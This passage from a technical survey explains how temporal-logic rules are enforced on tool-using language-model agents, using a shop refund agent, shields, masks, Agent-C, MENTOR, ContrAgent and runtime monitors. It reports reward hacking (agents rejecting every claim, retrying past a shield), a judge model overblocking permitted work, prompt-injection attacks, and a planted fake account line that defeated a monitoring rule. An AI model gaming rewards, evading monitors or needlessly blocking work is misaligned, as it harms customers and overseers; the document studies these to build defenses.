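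Reinforcement learning normally attaches a reward to a single step, but R1 is about order, so whether a `refund` call deserves a reward depends on what happened earlier. The standard solution is again a product, here of a Markov decision process (the environment) and an automaton that tracks the rule. Each state of the product is a pair `(s, q)`, where `s` is the current situation and `q` is the state of the automaton. When the situation changes to `s′`, the automaton reads `L(s′)`, the propositions that are now true, and moves to its next state. The learned policy takes both `s` and `q` as input, so it can treat a verified customer differently from an unverified one. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) explain in *DeepLTL* that the program never has to build the whole product, because it only keeps track of the current `q`.

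A *reward machine* is an automaton that also outputs a reward at each step. One for R1 and R3 could look like this:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | `verify_customer` succeeds | Verified | 0 |
| Unverified | The agent attempts a refund | Broken | −1 |
| Unverified or verified | `reject` succeeds | Closed | 1 |
| Verified | `refund` succeeds | Closed | 1 |

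Other events earn no reward and leave the state unchanged. The agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, where a reward at call `t` is multiplied by `γᵗ⁻¹` and `γ` is below 1.

In this example, with `γ = 0.9`, an agent that verifies the customer and then pays the claim gets a reward of 0.9, while one that rejects the claim immediately gets 1. Training would therefore produce an agent that rejects every claim. A shield built from the same rules would also permit this, but only training would encourage it, because training makes the rules the agent's goal and so rewards any shortcut they leave open.

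### When the highest reward goes to the wrong policy

For rules about endless runs, researchers use a Büchi automaton, which accepts any run that visits accepting states infinitely often. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the main ways to turn this condition into rewards. Hasanbeig and colleagues give a fixed reward whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state and nothing otherwise. Hahn and colleagues showed that, with discounting, this reward scheme can favour the wrong policy.

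Suppose the agent can either wait 100 steps for a warehouse report, which always lets it settle the case properly, or guess, which takes one step and works half the time. With `γ = 0.99`, waiting earns about 0.37 and guessing earns 0.5, so the agent learns to guess. Raising `γ` to 0.999 fixes this, but if the report takes 700 steps, the agent learns to guess again.

Hahn and colleagues proposed a different reward. Each time the agent reaches an accepting state, the run ends in a special final state with a small probability `1 − λ`, and the agent maximises its chance of ending there. With `λ = 0.99`, a run that keeps visiting accepting states forever is certain to end there, while a run with three visits has a chance of about 3%. For `λ` close enough to 1, the best policy under this reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. How close `λ` must be depends on the environment's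 probabilities, which the designer doesn't know.

Alur and colleagues prove that part of this problem is unavoidable. Even for a goal as simple as "eventually reach `b`", in some environments no discounted reward machine works for all transition probabilities. For any choice of rewards and discount, some probabilities make the goal so slow to reach that a worse policy earns more. Averaging rewards over time solves this for "eventually" and "never", but no single reward machine that reads only the labels works for "infinitely often" in every environment. They left open whether a translation could work if it also used the environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) later presents an optimality-preserving translation to average rewards.

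Another remedy is to apply the discount only at visits to accepting states. Jackermeier and Abate show that the resulting policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within `2 · log(1/γ) · O` of the best possible, where `O` is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that fail. With `γ = 0.99` and `O = 1`, the loss is at most about two percentage points. But an agent trained this way has no incentive to finish quickly, because it earns the same reward for settling a case in three calls as in three hundred.

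### A penalty in place of a ban

To avoid making the rules the goal, a designer can reward good work separately and treat violations as a cost. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes this form for language agents:

`maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ H`

Suppose a run has a cost of 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and the limit `H` is 0.05. A common training method subtracts `λ` times the cost from the reward and adjusts `λ` during training (this `λ` is a penalty, unrelated to the probability above). Suppose also that skipping the manager raises the expected reward of a run by 0.3. While `λ` is 0.1, skipping still increases the expected reward after the penalty, so violations exceed the limit and the program raises `λ`. Once `λ` passes 0.3, skipping lowers the expected reward after the penalty, and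 violations fall.

The limit applies to an average, so an allowed violation rate of 5% permits about 50 violations in 1,000 runs. A mask allows none, as long as its inputs are correct and every call passes through it. The average also doesn't show where the violations occur. If only 5% of the shop's cases involve refunds of 200 euros or more, the agent could skip the manager in every one of them and still meet the limit, so R2 would have no effect. A separate limit for large refunds would fix this. Setting `H` to zero makes the target strict but doesn't ensure that training reaches it.

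In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) use a stricter version in which the penalty depends on the state. Their method, GenZ-LTL, estimates the worst violation that lies ahead from each state and requires that estimate to be zero wherever the agent can still avoid a violation. So good behaviour in one situation can't make up for a violation in another. They call these limits hard constraints, but no program blocks an action that would break one.

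An agent trained with any penalty for violations learns partly from the ones it commits. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reduces these violations by having the agent learn a model of its environment and plan with it. A shop would still want to train the agent on simulated customers.

### Why practice can't always give a guarantee

Suppose the agent can request approval from two offices. Each request comes back as "pending" except with a small probability `p`, when the office gives a final answer. One office's final answer is always yes and the other's is always no, and the agent doesn't know which office is which. The formula is `F approved`, and there is no limit on the number of requests. An agent that always asks the right office is certain to get approval eventually, and one that always asks the wrong office never will.

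If each practice request has probability `p` of receiving a final answer, the chance of having received at least one after `N` requests is `1 − (1 − p)ᴺ`. If `p` is one in 100,000 and the agent has made 1,000 requests, that chance is about 1%. Until it receives a final answer, the agent can only guess. More practice raises the chance, but for any number of requests, a small enough `p` keeps it close to zero.

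Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, base their proof on pairs of environments like this. They require a method to find, in every environment and with probability at least `1 − δ`, a policy within `ε` of the best possible, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with `1/ε`, `1/δ` and the numbers of states and actions. In their construction, any method needs at least `log(2δ) / log(1 − p)` samples, which grows without limit as `p` approaches zero. They prove that such a method exists only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that after some fixed number of steps every run has definitely satisfied or violated it. When they ran existing algorithms with `p` between 0.1 and 0.001, the algorithms needed many more samples as `p` fell.

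Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety properties. An agent that endlessly repeats a call with a one-in-a-million risk of breaking the rule will eventually break it, whereas a call with no risk stays safe forever. No fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish the two calls.

Limiting the length of a run removes this obstacle. If the harness stops the refund agent after 25 calls, every rule has been either satisfied or violated by then, so the specification is finitary. The one-in-a-million risk per call adds up to at most 25 in a million over the run, and in general choosing the wrong office raises the risk by at most `25p`. A risk too small to appear in training then makes little difference to the result.

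For a language model, the guarantee exists in principle but would probably require far more practice runs than is feasible. The number of samples needed still grows with the number of states, and every different conversation with a customer is a different state.

Yang and colleagues list other assumptions that restore a guarantee. One is a known minimum for the transition probabilities. If the shop knows that every possible tool result occurs at least 1% of the time, `p` can't be arbitrarily small. Another is knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. A weaker option is an algorithm that returns an upper limit on its policy's shortfall, meaning how far the policy's chance of satisfying the formula is below the best possible. This limit can be as high as 1, in which case it guarantees nothing.

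### Following formulas that weren't in the training

If the refund agent states during a run that it will refund only order 81, it's too late to train on that formula. Training could help only if the learned policy takes the formula as an input and copes with new ones. DeepLTL, the method by Jackermeier and Abate, works like this:

1. During training, the agent practises random sequences of things to reach and avoid, such as "reach `e` without touching `h`, then reach `f`". It earns 1 for finishing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. The sequences get harder as it improves.
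2. Given a new formula, a program builds the automaton and lists the paths that lead to accepting states. Each path becomes a sequence of the same kind.
3. A second network, trained alongside the first, estimates how well the agent would do on each sequence, and the program picks the best.
4. The agent follows that sequence until the automaton changes state. Then the program picks again.

One test formula was `((a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) → F (e ∧ F (f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i)`. Until the agent reaches `h` with `i` still to come, it must follow any visit to `a`, `b`, `c` or `d` with visits to `e`, `f` and `g` in that order. On formulas of this difficulty, DeepLTL succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs in a seven-by-seven grid of letters, 90% to 98% with a simulated robot among coloured zones, and 86% to 100% in a third simulator. The researchers deliberately discounted every step, so a fast policy can score higher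 than a slightly more reliable one, which is questionable when the formula is a safety rule.

GenZ-LTL handles one reach-and-avoid step at a time, so a long formula is no less familiar to the agent than a short one. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods and others on formulas like those in training and on less familiar ones. The same group developed GenZ-LTL.

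| Environment | DeepLTL, familiar | DeepLTL, unfamiliar | GenZ-LTL, familiar | GenZ-LTL, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid | 83% | 70% | 98% | 94% |
| Robot among zones | 84% | 71% | 98% | 96% |
| Robot arm | 98% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Many of the failed runs ended before the agent had finished. On the unfamiliar formulas, DeepLTL broke an "avoid" rule in 3%, 13% and 2% of runs, and GenZ-LTL did so in 0%, 1% and 0%.

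Rules are harder to keep in longer runs. In the GenZ-LTL paper, Guo and colleagues let the agents run for ten times as long as in training. In the zone environment, GenZ-LTL then broke an "avoid" rule in 3% to 7% of runs, and DeepLTL did so in 13% to 39%. Even GenZ-LTL's rate would be too high for a rule about paying out money.

An agent that handles one step at a time can also make later steps harder or impossible. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot told to approach a shelf and then pick up a hammer. If the robot considers only the first step, it may go to a shelf with no hammer. In the refund case with four calls, an agent that considers only approval could likewise ask the manager again and have no call left for the notice. DeepLTL plans ahead, but it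 must first build the whole automaton and list every accepting path, which takes a lot of computation for complex formulas. Abate and colleagues instead build only the parts of the automaton that the agent reaches.

Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, compared six methods and found this trade-off more generally. The methods that plan ahead work less well as the number of propositions grows, while those that handle many propositions better don't plan ahead and rely on assumptions about the particular environment.

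The number of propositions would matter to a shop, because `verified(81)` and `verified(82)` are different propositions. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) treat such propositions as one predicate with a parameter, so an agent can apply what it learned with one value to another. They tested this on robotic manipulation and groups of drones. Grounding is another difficulty, because most of these methods assume a program correctly reports which propositions are true. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) studies agents that start without this information.

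All these results come from grid worlds and simulators. Anand and colleagues applied LTL rules to language model agents that call tools, but their system, MENTOR, enforces the rules during the run and doesn't train the model to follow them.

### Rules in plain language

Some researchers train the agent directly on the text of a constraint instead of translating it into a temporal-logic formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces HazardWorld, a benchmark in which an agent must earn rewards without breaking constraints written as free text. One network converts the text into a numerical representation of which states are forbidden and when. A second network uses this representation to choose actions.

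The text is embedded rather than compiled into a formula that a person could read or a solver could compare with another. To find out whether the agent takes "200 euros or more" to include exactly 200, the shop would have to test it with that amount, and one correct answer wouldn't guarantee that it does the same with the next customer.

Many early methods also needed a hand-written cost function for training, so somebody had to formalise each rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) removes this step by using a language model to infer the costs from the text of the rules. If the language model interprets a rule incorrectly, the agent learns to follow the wrong constraint.

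*From Text to Trajectory* (2024) deals with constraints that apply to a whole run, where it is hard to tell which steps caused a violation. When an agent breaks R1, the forbidden event is the refund, but the mistake could equally be skipping verification earlier. The method learns how much each step contributed to the violation, a task known as credit assignment, so nobody has to score each step by hand.

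One advantage of embedding over compiling is that a network can learn a rough sense of a rule from examples, even if the rule has no predicate that a tool can check. "Ask for a photo unless it would upset the customer" is such a rule. A shop might reasonably train its agent on rules like that and enforce R1 and R2 with a program.

### Removing the shield after training

An agent that never breaks a rule while training behind a shield may not have learned the rule and may still need the shield, as a simple calculation shows.

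Suppose the agent gives each of its six tools a score and picks a tool with probability proportional to `e` raised to that score. All scores start at 0. When a case opens, the mask blocks `refund` and `done`. Training raises the score of `verify_customer` to 3 and leaves the others at 0. With the mask, the agent verifies first in 87% of cases and never pays first. Without the mask, it pays before verifying in 4% of cases. The score for `refund` is still 0 because the agent could never choose that call and so learned nothing about it.

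Training a neural network on one action also shifts its scores for others, so a masked action's score could drift up or down. A language model starts with tendencies from its earlier training. If it already tends to pay immediately and apologetically, masking the payment call during training may do little to change that.

A shield that refuses calls has a different problem, because the agent may not learn to follow the rule itself. The agent can try the refund first, get a refusal, verify the customer and try again. Unless refusals are penalized, it still earns the full reward for closing the case, so it has little reason to verify first. Without the shield, its first attempt would send the refund to an unverified customer.

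Penalising refused calls, the obvious remedy, can make learning harder, as it did in the larger grid world that Alshiekh and colleagues tested.

Before removing the shield, the shop can estimate the risk by counting the runs in which the shield refuses a call for breaking R1. A run is the same with or without the shield until the first refusal, so if 30 of 1,000 runs contain such a refusal, about 30 would have broken R1 without the shield. Even with no such refusals in 1,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. Checking R1 takes almost no time compared with generating a model's response, so the shop would gain very little by accepting that risk.

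## Enforcing order and obligations on a running agent

If the shop keeps the shield, the harness has to apply it to a model that writes its tool calls one token at a time. The harness can intervene while the model is writing a call or after the call is complete, and it can add advice when it refuses a call. The systems in this section enforce rules that come from developers, operators or researchers, not from the agent.

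### Masking, refusing and advising

| Method | What the program does | Needs the model's token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Gives zero probability to tokens that lead only to forbidden calls | Yes |
| Gate | Refuses to run a finished call | No |
| Advice | Returns the refusal with a reason and a permitted next call | No |

Kamath and colleagues point out that commercial providers don't reveal the probability of every possible next token. In practice, the shop can therefore use masks only with open-weight models it runs itself, but it can use gates and advice with any model.

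Consider the first step of a refund case, when the customer has complained about order 81 and nobody has verified anything. R1 rules out `refund` and R3 rules out `done`. MENTOR can mask both names, and it can also boost calls that make progress towards an open duty. It adds 0.5 to the probability of such a call, and more if the agent keeps putting it off, then rescales all the probabilities. With invented starting values, and treating each tool name as a single token, this gives:

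| Tool | Model alone | With the mask | With mask and boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| `verify_customer` | 20% | 57% | 52% |
| `reject` | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| `ask_manager` | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| `notify` | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| `done` | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the program counts both `verify_customer` and `reject` as progress towards R3. Because a rejection closes the case, the boost nearly triples the probability of `reject`. The shop might therefore prefer to use the mask without the boost, at least until R3 requires more than just any decision.

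Real models often split a tool's name into several tokens. If `refund` and `reject` both start with the token `re`, masking `re` would block both tools. MENTOR leaves shared tokens unmasked, so it blocks `refund` by masking the next token, `fund`.

Without access to the probabilities, the harness lets the model finish `refund(order=81, amount=150)`, refuses to run it and returns advice. In MENTOR's format, the message would be:

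```
[SHIELD] Blocked refund(order=81, amount=150).
- Policy rule for order 81: no refund before the customer
  is verified. (R1)
First: verify_customer(order=81)
```

### Why a mask still needs a gate

Once the customer is verified, the mask allows the name `refund` and must then restrict the arguments. Suppose the agent has verified orders 81 and 82, but the manager has approved a refund of 350 euros on order 81 only.

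| | `amount=150` | `amount=350` |
|---|---|---|
| `order=81` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `order=82` | Allowed | Forbidden |

Every value in this table appears in at least one allowed call, so a mask that treats each argument separately can't remove any of them. The model can still write `order=82` followed by `amount=350`. MENTOR's mask has this gap, which is why Anand and colleagues check the finished call again before it runs. A mask could close the gap by working out the allowed amounts once the model has written the order number, but then the program would have to evaluate the rules in the middle of each call.

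### Agent-C's rules

Agent-C, released in December 2025, checks complete tool calls. Developers write its rules using five predicates, which they can combine with "and", "or" and "not". In these predicates, `P` and `Q` are tools, and `c` and `d` are conditions.

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Before(P, c, Q, d)` | Whenever the agent calls `P` and `c` holds, it has already made a call to `Q` that satisfies `d` |
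| `After(P, c, Q, d)` | Whenever the agent calls `P` and `c` holds, it later makes a call to `Q` that satisfies `d` |
| `Seq(P, c, Q, d)` | The run contains a call to `P` satisfying `c`, and later a call to `Q` satisfying `d` |
| `Forall(P, c)` | Every call to `P` satisfies `c` |
| `Exists(P, c)` | At least one call to `P` satisfies `c` |

R2 could look like this:

```
before(refund(order=o, amount=a), a >= 200,
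       m:ask_manager(order=p, amount=b),
       p == o && b == a && output(m) == "approved")
```

The variables tie the approval to the refund's order and amount, so one rule covers every refund. Rules can refer to the results of earlier calls but not of later ones, which is enough for R1 and R2. R3 fits less well because `Exists` can require a call to `refund` or `reject` but can't require that the payment went through, so a failed refund would count as closing the case.

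### The solver check and regeneration

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C goes through these steps:

1. It reads the tool's name and arguments and checks their types.
2. It looks up any stored facts that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one formula of first-order logic.
4. The solver Z3 searches for a way to continue the run that satisfies every rule. If one exists, the call runs.
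5. If none exists, the program discards the call and the model generates another.
6. After a fixed number of failures, the program substitutes a harmless call named `emit_error`, whose message reports the likely reasons to the model.

With an open-weight model, step 5 can rewind to the start of the tool's name and continue from there. With a commercial model, the program has to resend the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on retail tasks using the small model Qwen3-8B. Rewinding used an average of 359 output tokens per model call, compared with 600 for resending the prompt, and the agent completed 42.1% of its tasks instead of 36.5%.

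Step 4 is more lenient than a game-based shield because it requires only one possible successful continuation, even if that continuation depends on other people's cooperation. Suppose the shop requires a refund after any notice that promises one, and the agent is about to promise 350 euros before asking the manager. Agent-C would allow the notice, since the manager might approve. If the manager keeps refusing, the agent can't keep its promise, and the run can't end normally. A game-based shield would block the notice until the manager approved.

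This doesn't contradict Kamath and colleagues' proof that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules, because the proof doesn't cover runs that end in Agent-C's error outcome.

### What Agent-C changed

Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%, averaged over 199 tasks. Agent-C raised both figures to 100%. In 34 of the tasks, which were adversarial, a simulated customer tried to obtain something forbidden, such as another customer's order details. On the other 165, both models followed the rules about 86% of the time without Agent-C, but Claude followed them in only 24% of the adversarial retail tasks.

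Usefulness rose as well. These are the results for the ordinary tasks:

| Model | Tasks | Rules followed, unguarded | Useful runs, unguarded | Useful runs, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

A run counts as useful only if the agent completed the task and also kept the rules. An unguarded agent that finished the job by breaking a rule gets no credit, so part of the improvement may come from runs that would have finished the job either way. (The paper's overall averages, 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, don't match the task-weighted averages of these figures, but they show the same direction.)

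Weaker models gained more from Agent-C. It raised Qwen3-32B's score on retail tasks from 25.5% to 53.3%, compared with 37.4% under AgentSpec's handwritten rules. On airline tasks, AgentSpec scored slightly higher, with 38.7% to Agent-C's 35.8%. Agent-C also made ordinary tasks take 44% longer with this model.

### A model-written rule with a gap

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy text. With these rules, Qwen3-8B conformed in every run and completed 42.1% of its tasks, the same results as with the handwritten rules.

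The paper prints one rule in both its handwritten and model-written versions. The handwritten version lets the agent open a customer's record only after it has identified that customer. The model's version has a wildcard in place of the customer's ID, so unless another rule restores the link, an agent could identify one customer and open the record of another. This is the same mistake as leaving the order number out of R1.

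The model's version also joins six ordering requirements with "or". An agent would have to break all six to violate that part, so it rules out almost nothing. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct, and the benchmark scores did not show a difference between them.

### From a manual to MENTOR's rules

MENTOR, from October 2026, compiles an operator's manual and tests the translation as it goes:

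1. A *translator* model turns the manual into temporal formulas, plus separate constraints on the arguments of calls.
2. An *evaluator* model writes test traces from the manual and labels each as compliant or not.
3. Ordinary code applies the rules to the traces and reports every disagreement with the labels.
4. The translator corrects the rule, or contests the label by pointing to the manual. An *orchestrator* model settles disputes that remain.

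The loop stops when the rules and labels agree or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. It automates the use of labelled traces, but Claude Opus 5 ran the whole loop, so it might not catch a misreading that the translator and evaluator share. Anand and colleagues accept that agreement is only some evidence that the rules are right.

Success depended heavily on which model wrote the rules. In a company operations domain, Llama 3.1 as the agent succeeded in all three runs on 47% of tasks with rules from GPT-5.5, 38% with rules from Opus 5, and 11% with rules from Qwen3.8.

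### Template, argument solver and labelling model

MENTOR computes a strategy template from the temporal formulas once for each manual, to tell unsafe tools from those that make progress. Z3 then checks the arguments and, if they break a constraint, can search for values that don't. When an agent tried to book business class without a valid reason, MENTOR suggested the same booking in economy. That repair is sensible, but others might not be. Under R2, the solver could respond to an unapproved refund of 250 euros by suggesting 199, which obeys the rule but leaves the customer 51 euros short, so the advice for R2 should always be to ask the manager.

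The template and the solver need structured facts, but requests and some tool results arrive as prose. A *labelling model* turns the user's request into a record with fixed fields and gives each free-text result at most one label from a short list. If the manager replies "fine, but no more than 250", a list containing only "approved" and "refused" has no correct label. The shop would need a label for partial approval, or a form for the manager to fill in.

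With a poor labelling model, the shield can make the agent succeed less often than it would with no shield. One test domain, Sneaky Sasquatch, includes tasks such as treating a patient with low magnesium. With no shield, the agent Qwen3 succeeded in all five runs on 33% of the tasks. With MENTOR and GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, it succeeded in all three runs on 80%. With each of five open-weight models that had no special training for labelling, the three-run figure was between 2% and 7%. With a small open model that the researchers fine-tuned for labelling, it was 68%.

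### When advice helps

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it only if all five runs succeeded. These are the results for two commercial models with gates and advice:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
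| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so Haiku's small gain in retail could be chance.

Advice seems to account for a good part of the benefit. In the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and 5 runs ended without a flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, blocked 50 calls in a row in one run, including harmless searches, because it had misread the manual.

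Advice only helps if the agent follows it. In the low-magnesium task, Llama 3.1 tried to give the patient milk before checking the inventory. MENTOR blocked the call and named the right one, but the agent repeated the blocked call until the run ended. With a mask, the agent couldn't write that call, so it checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

Across that domain, Llama succeeded on 21% of tasks with no shield, 9% with advice and 42% with the mask. Qwen3.6, a stronger model, showed the opposite pattern on retail tasks, succeeding on 21% with no shield, 39% with advice and 18% with the mask. A capable model can probably make better use of an explanation, while altering its probabilities may disrupt its writing.

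### Conformance and success

Agent-C's 100% and MENTOR's 40% measure different things. Agent-C's figure shows that its runs obeyed the rules the program enforced, as expected from the proof. If a developer leaves out a rule or translates it wrongly, conformance to the encoded rules can still be 100%.

The tests of MENTOR used each benchmark's own evaluator, which doesn't depend on MENTOR's translation. A run can fail these tests because the compiled rules don't match the manual, the labelling model made a mistake, or the agent never finished the task. These additional ways to fail partly explain the lower score.

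MENTOR and the benchmark in the table above come from the same research group, but advice also improved results on AgentOrca, which another group built. In AgentOrca's banking tasks, advice raised Llama's five-run success from 0% to 76% and Qwen3.6's from 82% to 90%.

A separate benchmark can score runs incorrectly. Anand and colleagues found that the scorer of SOP-Bench ignores the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-registration tasks, 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs scored as successful had registered a patient with details that didn't match the agent's own lookups.

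Scores based only on the outcome can also hide broken rules. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded customer-service runs by Claude 3.7, an older model. It reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but there was no task on which it also followed every rule in all four. However, 97% to 99% of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which is much less serious than paying the wrong person.

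### Contracts between the agent and its environment

Each rule in ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, is a contract with an *assumption* about the environment and a *guarantee* that the agent must keep. In the shop, the assumption could be that `verify_customer` returns a valid answer, and the guarantee could be R1. If the verification service breaks down, ContrAgent's report attributes the failure to the service, not the agent.

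ContrAgent also returns advice. If a rule requires an immediate response, the program names the required call and rejects any other. If the response can come at any time, the program lets the agent continue and lists any outstanding duties when the session ends. A duty that the agent still doesn't fulfil counts as a violation.

The program checks each contract separately, which can leave an agent stuck. Suppose one contract requires a refund immediately after a notice promising it, and another contains R2. If the agent promises a 350-euro refund without approval, the first contract rejects every call except `refund`, and the second rejects `refund`. ContrAgent tests its contracts for conflicts beforehand, but these two pass because an agent that gets approval first can satisfy both.

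The main live test used SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven domains and marks whether the policy permits each one. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
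| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

This is better evidence than conformance alone, because the benchmark also penalises overblocking. The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent but also stopped three quarters of the permitted ones. Rules in the prompt worked less well as their number grew. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with rules in its prompt completed only 18% of what the policy permitted, while ContrAgent completed at least 77% regardless of the number of constraints.

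### Monitoring with first-order temporal logic

Plain LTL needs a separate copy of R1 for every order. *First-order temporal logic* has variables, so one formula covers them all:

`G ∀o (refund(o) → O verified(o))`

`∀o` means "for every order `o`", and `O` ("once") means that something is true now or was true earlier. The *metric* version of the logic adds time limits, so the shop could require a verification from the past 24 hours.

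Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well such rules separate attacks from ordinary work. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor, without running an agent. Five general rules required approval before the agent deleted something, switched off a protection, paid money, sent data out or changed a device's settings.

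The general rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in the STAC collection and 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Using these rules to block calls could therefore stop nearly three in ten harmless runs, although a live agent might recover from a refusal. For this reason, Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the rules to select runs for human review, not to block calls.

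The false alarms come from AgentDojo's recordings, not from the logic. The user gives one instruction and has no further turn, so the recordings contain no approvals, and the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. In τ-bench, where the agent and the customer converse, 52.5% of the recorded runs contain a clear approval before the agent changes anything. The same rules should be more precise on runs like those, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks to test them on.

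A more specific rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account's earlier data. Compared with a rule that flagged every unapproved payment, it cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24% but also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

An attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line formatted like an account entry, which cleared 94% of the payments the rule would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. The shop's `verified(o)` should likewise depend on the reply to `verify_customer`, not on text elsewhere in the trace that looks like one.

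ContrAgent achieved a much lower false-alarm rate on AgentDojo. When Xiao and colleagues replayed runs from 22 models, it reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and raised false alarms on 0.8% of harmless tasks. The rules used the benchmark's reference solutions to identify each task's legitimate recipients. A shop would need to get the same information from its order records. Most of the attacks ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call, so no gate on tool calls could have caught them.

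### Robots that follow language models

Safety Chip (2023) and RoboGuard (2025) apply a similar method to robots controlled by language models. Both compile safety rules from English into LTL and check the robot's planned actions against the formulas. According to Xiao and colleagues, Safety Chip masks actions that would break a rule. Grounding is usually harder for a robot than for the refund agent because it depends on sensors rather than a structured reply from one tool.

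### Refusals based on the agent's own limits

If the agent has stated that it will refund only order 81 and then calls `refund(order=82, amount=150)`, a gate can refuse the call as usual, but the refusal message must give different advice. After a refusal under R1, the agent can verify the customer and try again. Under narrowing, no later call can lift a limit that the agent has stated, so the message should state that the limit stands for the rest of the run and suggest handing order 82 to a person. Inviting the agent to revise its limit would make the limit ineffective.

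The program also shouldn't repair the call. A solver searching for permitted arguments could change order 82 to 81 and suggest a refund that the agent may already have paid. If the program discards the call and has the model write another, as Agent-C does, it should still record the first attempt, because a departure from the stated plan may be the earliest sign that the agent misread the case or that someone tampered with its instructions.

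## Requiring a proof for each action

Every gate described so far determines whether a call is allowed without relying on the agent's explanation. In another design, the agent must justify each call with a formal proof that the call follows the rules. A program can check the proof, so there is no need to trust whoever wrote it.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee looked for a way to let an operating system run small programs from untrusted sources inside its kernel, where a faulty program could corrupt the whole machine. One example was a packet filter, which decides which network data an application receives. A 1997 paper by Necula describes *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program.

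Finding the proof may take ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. The untrusted party has to find the proof, and a mistake or lie in it only gets the program rejected.

### How a contract becomes something to prove

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this idea to tool calls. The system, PC2, can bind a person's own assistant or an agent that a client hires from another company. The agent runs in a sandbox controlled by a program named the Airlock, which holds the money and documents and provides the only route to the tools. It works like this:

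1. The parties agree on *clauses*, conditions that must hold at every moment, such as a spending limit.
2. Each tool comes with a *model* that lists every state that could arise while it runs, including errors, half-finished payments and changes from outside.
3. The Airlock shows the agent a *view*, the part of the current state that the agent may see.
4. The agent chooses a call and attaches a proof.
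5. The Airlock derives the statement that the proof has to establish from the clauses, the model and the view.
6. If the proof is correct, the call runs. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason and can try again.

The derived statement is the *proof obligation*, which has nothing to do with obligations such as R3. Let `C(s)` mean that state `s` satisfies the clauses, and `D(s, s′)` that state `s′` could arise during the call if it starts in `s`. For every state `s` that fits the view and satisfies the clauses, the agent must prove:

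`(∃s′ D(s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′ (D(s, s′) → C(s′)))`

The part after `∧` requires every state that the call could produce to satisfy the clauses. The part before it requires the model to list at least one such state. Without that requirement, any call that the model doesn't cover would satisfy the obligation vacuously and run.

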